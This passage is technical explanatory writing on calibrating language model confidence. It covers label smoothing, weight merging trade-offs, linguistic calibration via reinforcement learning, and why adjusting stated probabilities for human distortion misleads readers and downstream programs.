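Label smoothing gives the right token a training target of 1 − β + β/K, where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With β at 0.1, the target is just over 90%. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned several models with and without label smoothing in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. For Llama3-8B trained on a Tülu 3 dataset, smoothing lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU from 0.050 to 0.012, while accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.6%. For Mistral-7B trained on another dataset, ECE fell from 0.134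 to 0.094 and accuracy rose by one percentage point.

Label smoothing pulls every prediction toward an even spread of probability, so it can restrain an overconfident model but would make a model that already hedges even less confident. It also helped the smallest Llama models much less. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the models' large vocabularies and small internal size, which together limit how confident they can become. The experiments stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the benefit would survive a later round of DPO.

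Merging requires no training. Hu and colleagues blended the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of a base model with those of its tuned version. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval measures how often a model follows exact instructions, such as a minimum length. The last column is a safety score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language.

| Share of tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen safety |
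|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The half-and-half blend is more accurate than either the base model or the tuned model, and has half the tuned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues emphasise this result, but the last two columns show that the blend follows far fewer instructions than the tuned model and that its safety score is no better than the base model's. Even the 90% blend, which follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model, loses most of the safety gained in tuning. Merging partly reverses all the effects of tuning, including the useful ones. The brief fine-tuning that Xiao and colleagues used as a repair and Leng and colleagues' changes to the reward preserved more of the tuned model's helpfulness.

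### Which number should the model state?

The methods described so far aim for probabilities that match how often claims turn out to be true. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band, Xuechen Li, Tengyu Ma and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead call a text calibrated if its readers go on to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence in its paragraphs. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, where another model stood in for the reader and forecast the answers to questions on the topic. The reward was based on a proper scoring rule applied to those forecasts. The resulting text led to better-calibrated forecasts than text from models tuned for factual accuracy, with comparable accuracy.

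This test suits ordinary prose, where a paragraph contains many claims and "probably" means different things to different readers. It also discourages statements that are true but too vague to be informative. Its weakness is that the simulated reader may interpret words differently from real people. If the model takes "likely" to mean 60% and people take it to mean 80%, training will produce text that is miscalibrated for human readers.

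Linguistic calibration does not require a model to compensate for the inverse-S curve. Someone who reads "90%" and reports a belief of 90% has made a calibrated forecast, even if they then gamble as though the chance were 75%. Compensating for the curve means judging the statement by the reader's action instead, which requires stating a number that the developer knows is wrong. The case for compensating is strongest when one person must act at once on one forecast. In the experiment by Nizri and colleagues, adjusted forecasts guided people's decisions more consistently, but people did not trust them more.

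The adjustment works only for the reader it was designed for. If a developer assumes a log-odds slope of ½ and therefore states 98.8% for a true 90%, only a reader with that slope will interpret the number as 90%.

| Reader's slope | Acts on an honest 90% as if it were | Acts on an adjusted 98.8% as if it were |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 75% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 97% |
| 1 | 90% | 98.8% |

The reader with no distortion now treats a one-in-ten risk of failure as about one in eighty. Since estimates of the human curve vary widely between people and tasks, a single adjustment will mislead many readers. Those who use the model often may also notice that its "98.8%" fails one time in ten and start discounting it, and the adjustment will then stop working.

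Programs don't weight probabilities along an inverse-S curve unless someone builds that in. Suppose a planning program asks a model about ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and multiplies the answers. It would calculate a 35% chance that all ten will succeed if the model's answers are calibrated, but 88% if they are adjusted, and it may then go ahead with a plan that will probably fail. The program cannot recover the true figure unless it knows which adjustment the developer made.

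For these reasons, the calibrated probability is the better default. A developer who wants to help a particular kind of reader can keep that probability and change how it is presented, for example by adding that 10 of 100 similar cases go wrong. If the aim is a better decision, the model can openly recommend one without changing the number.
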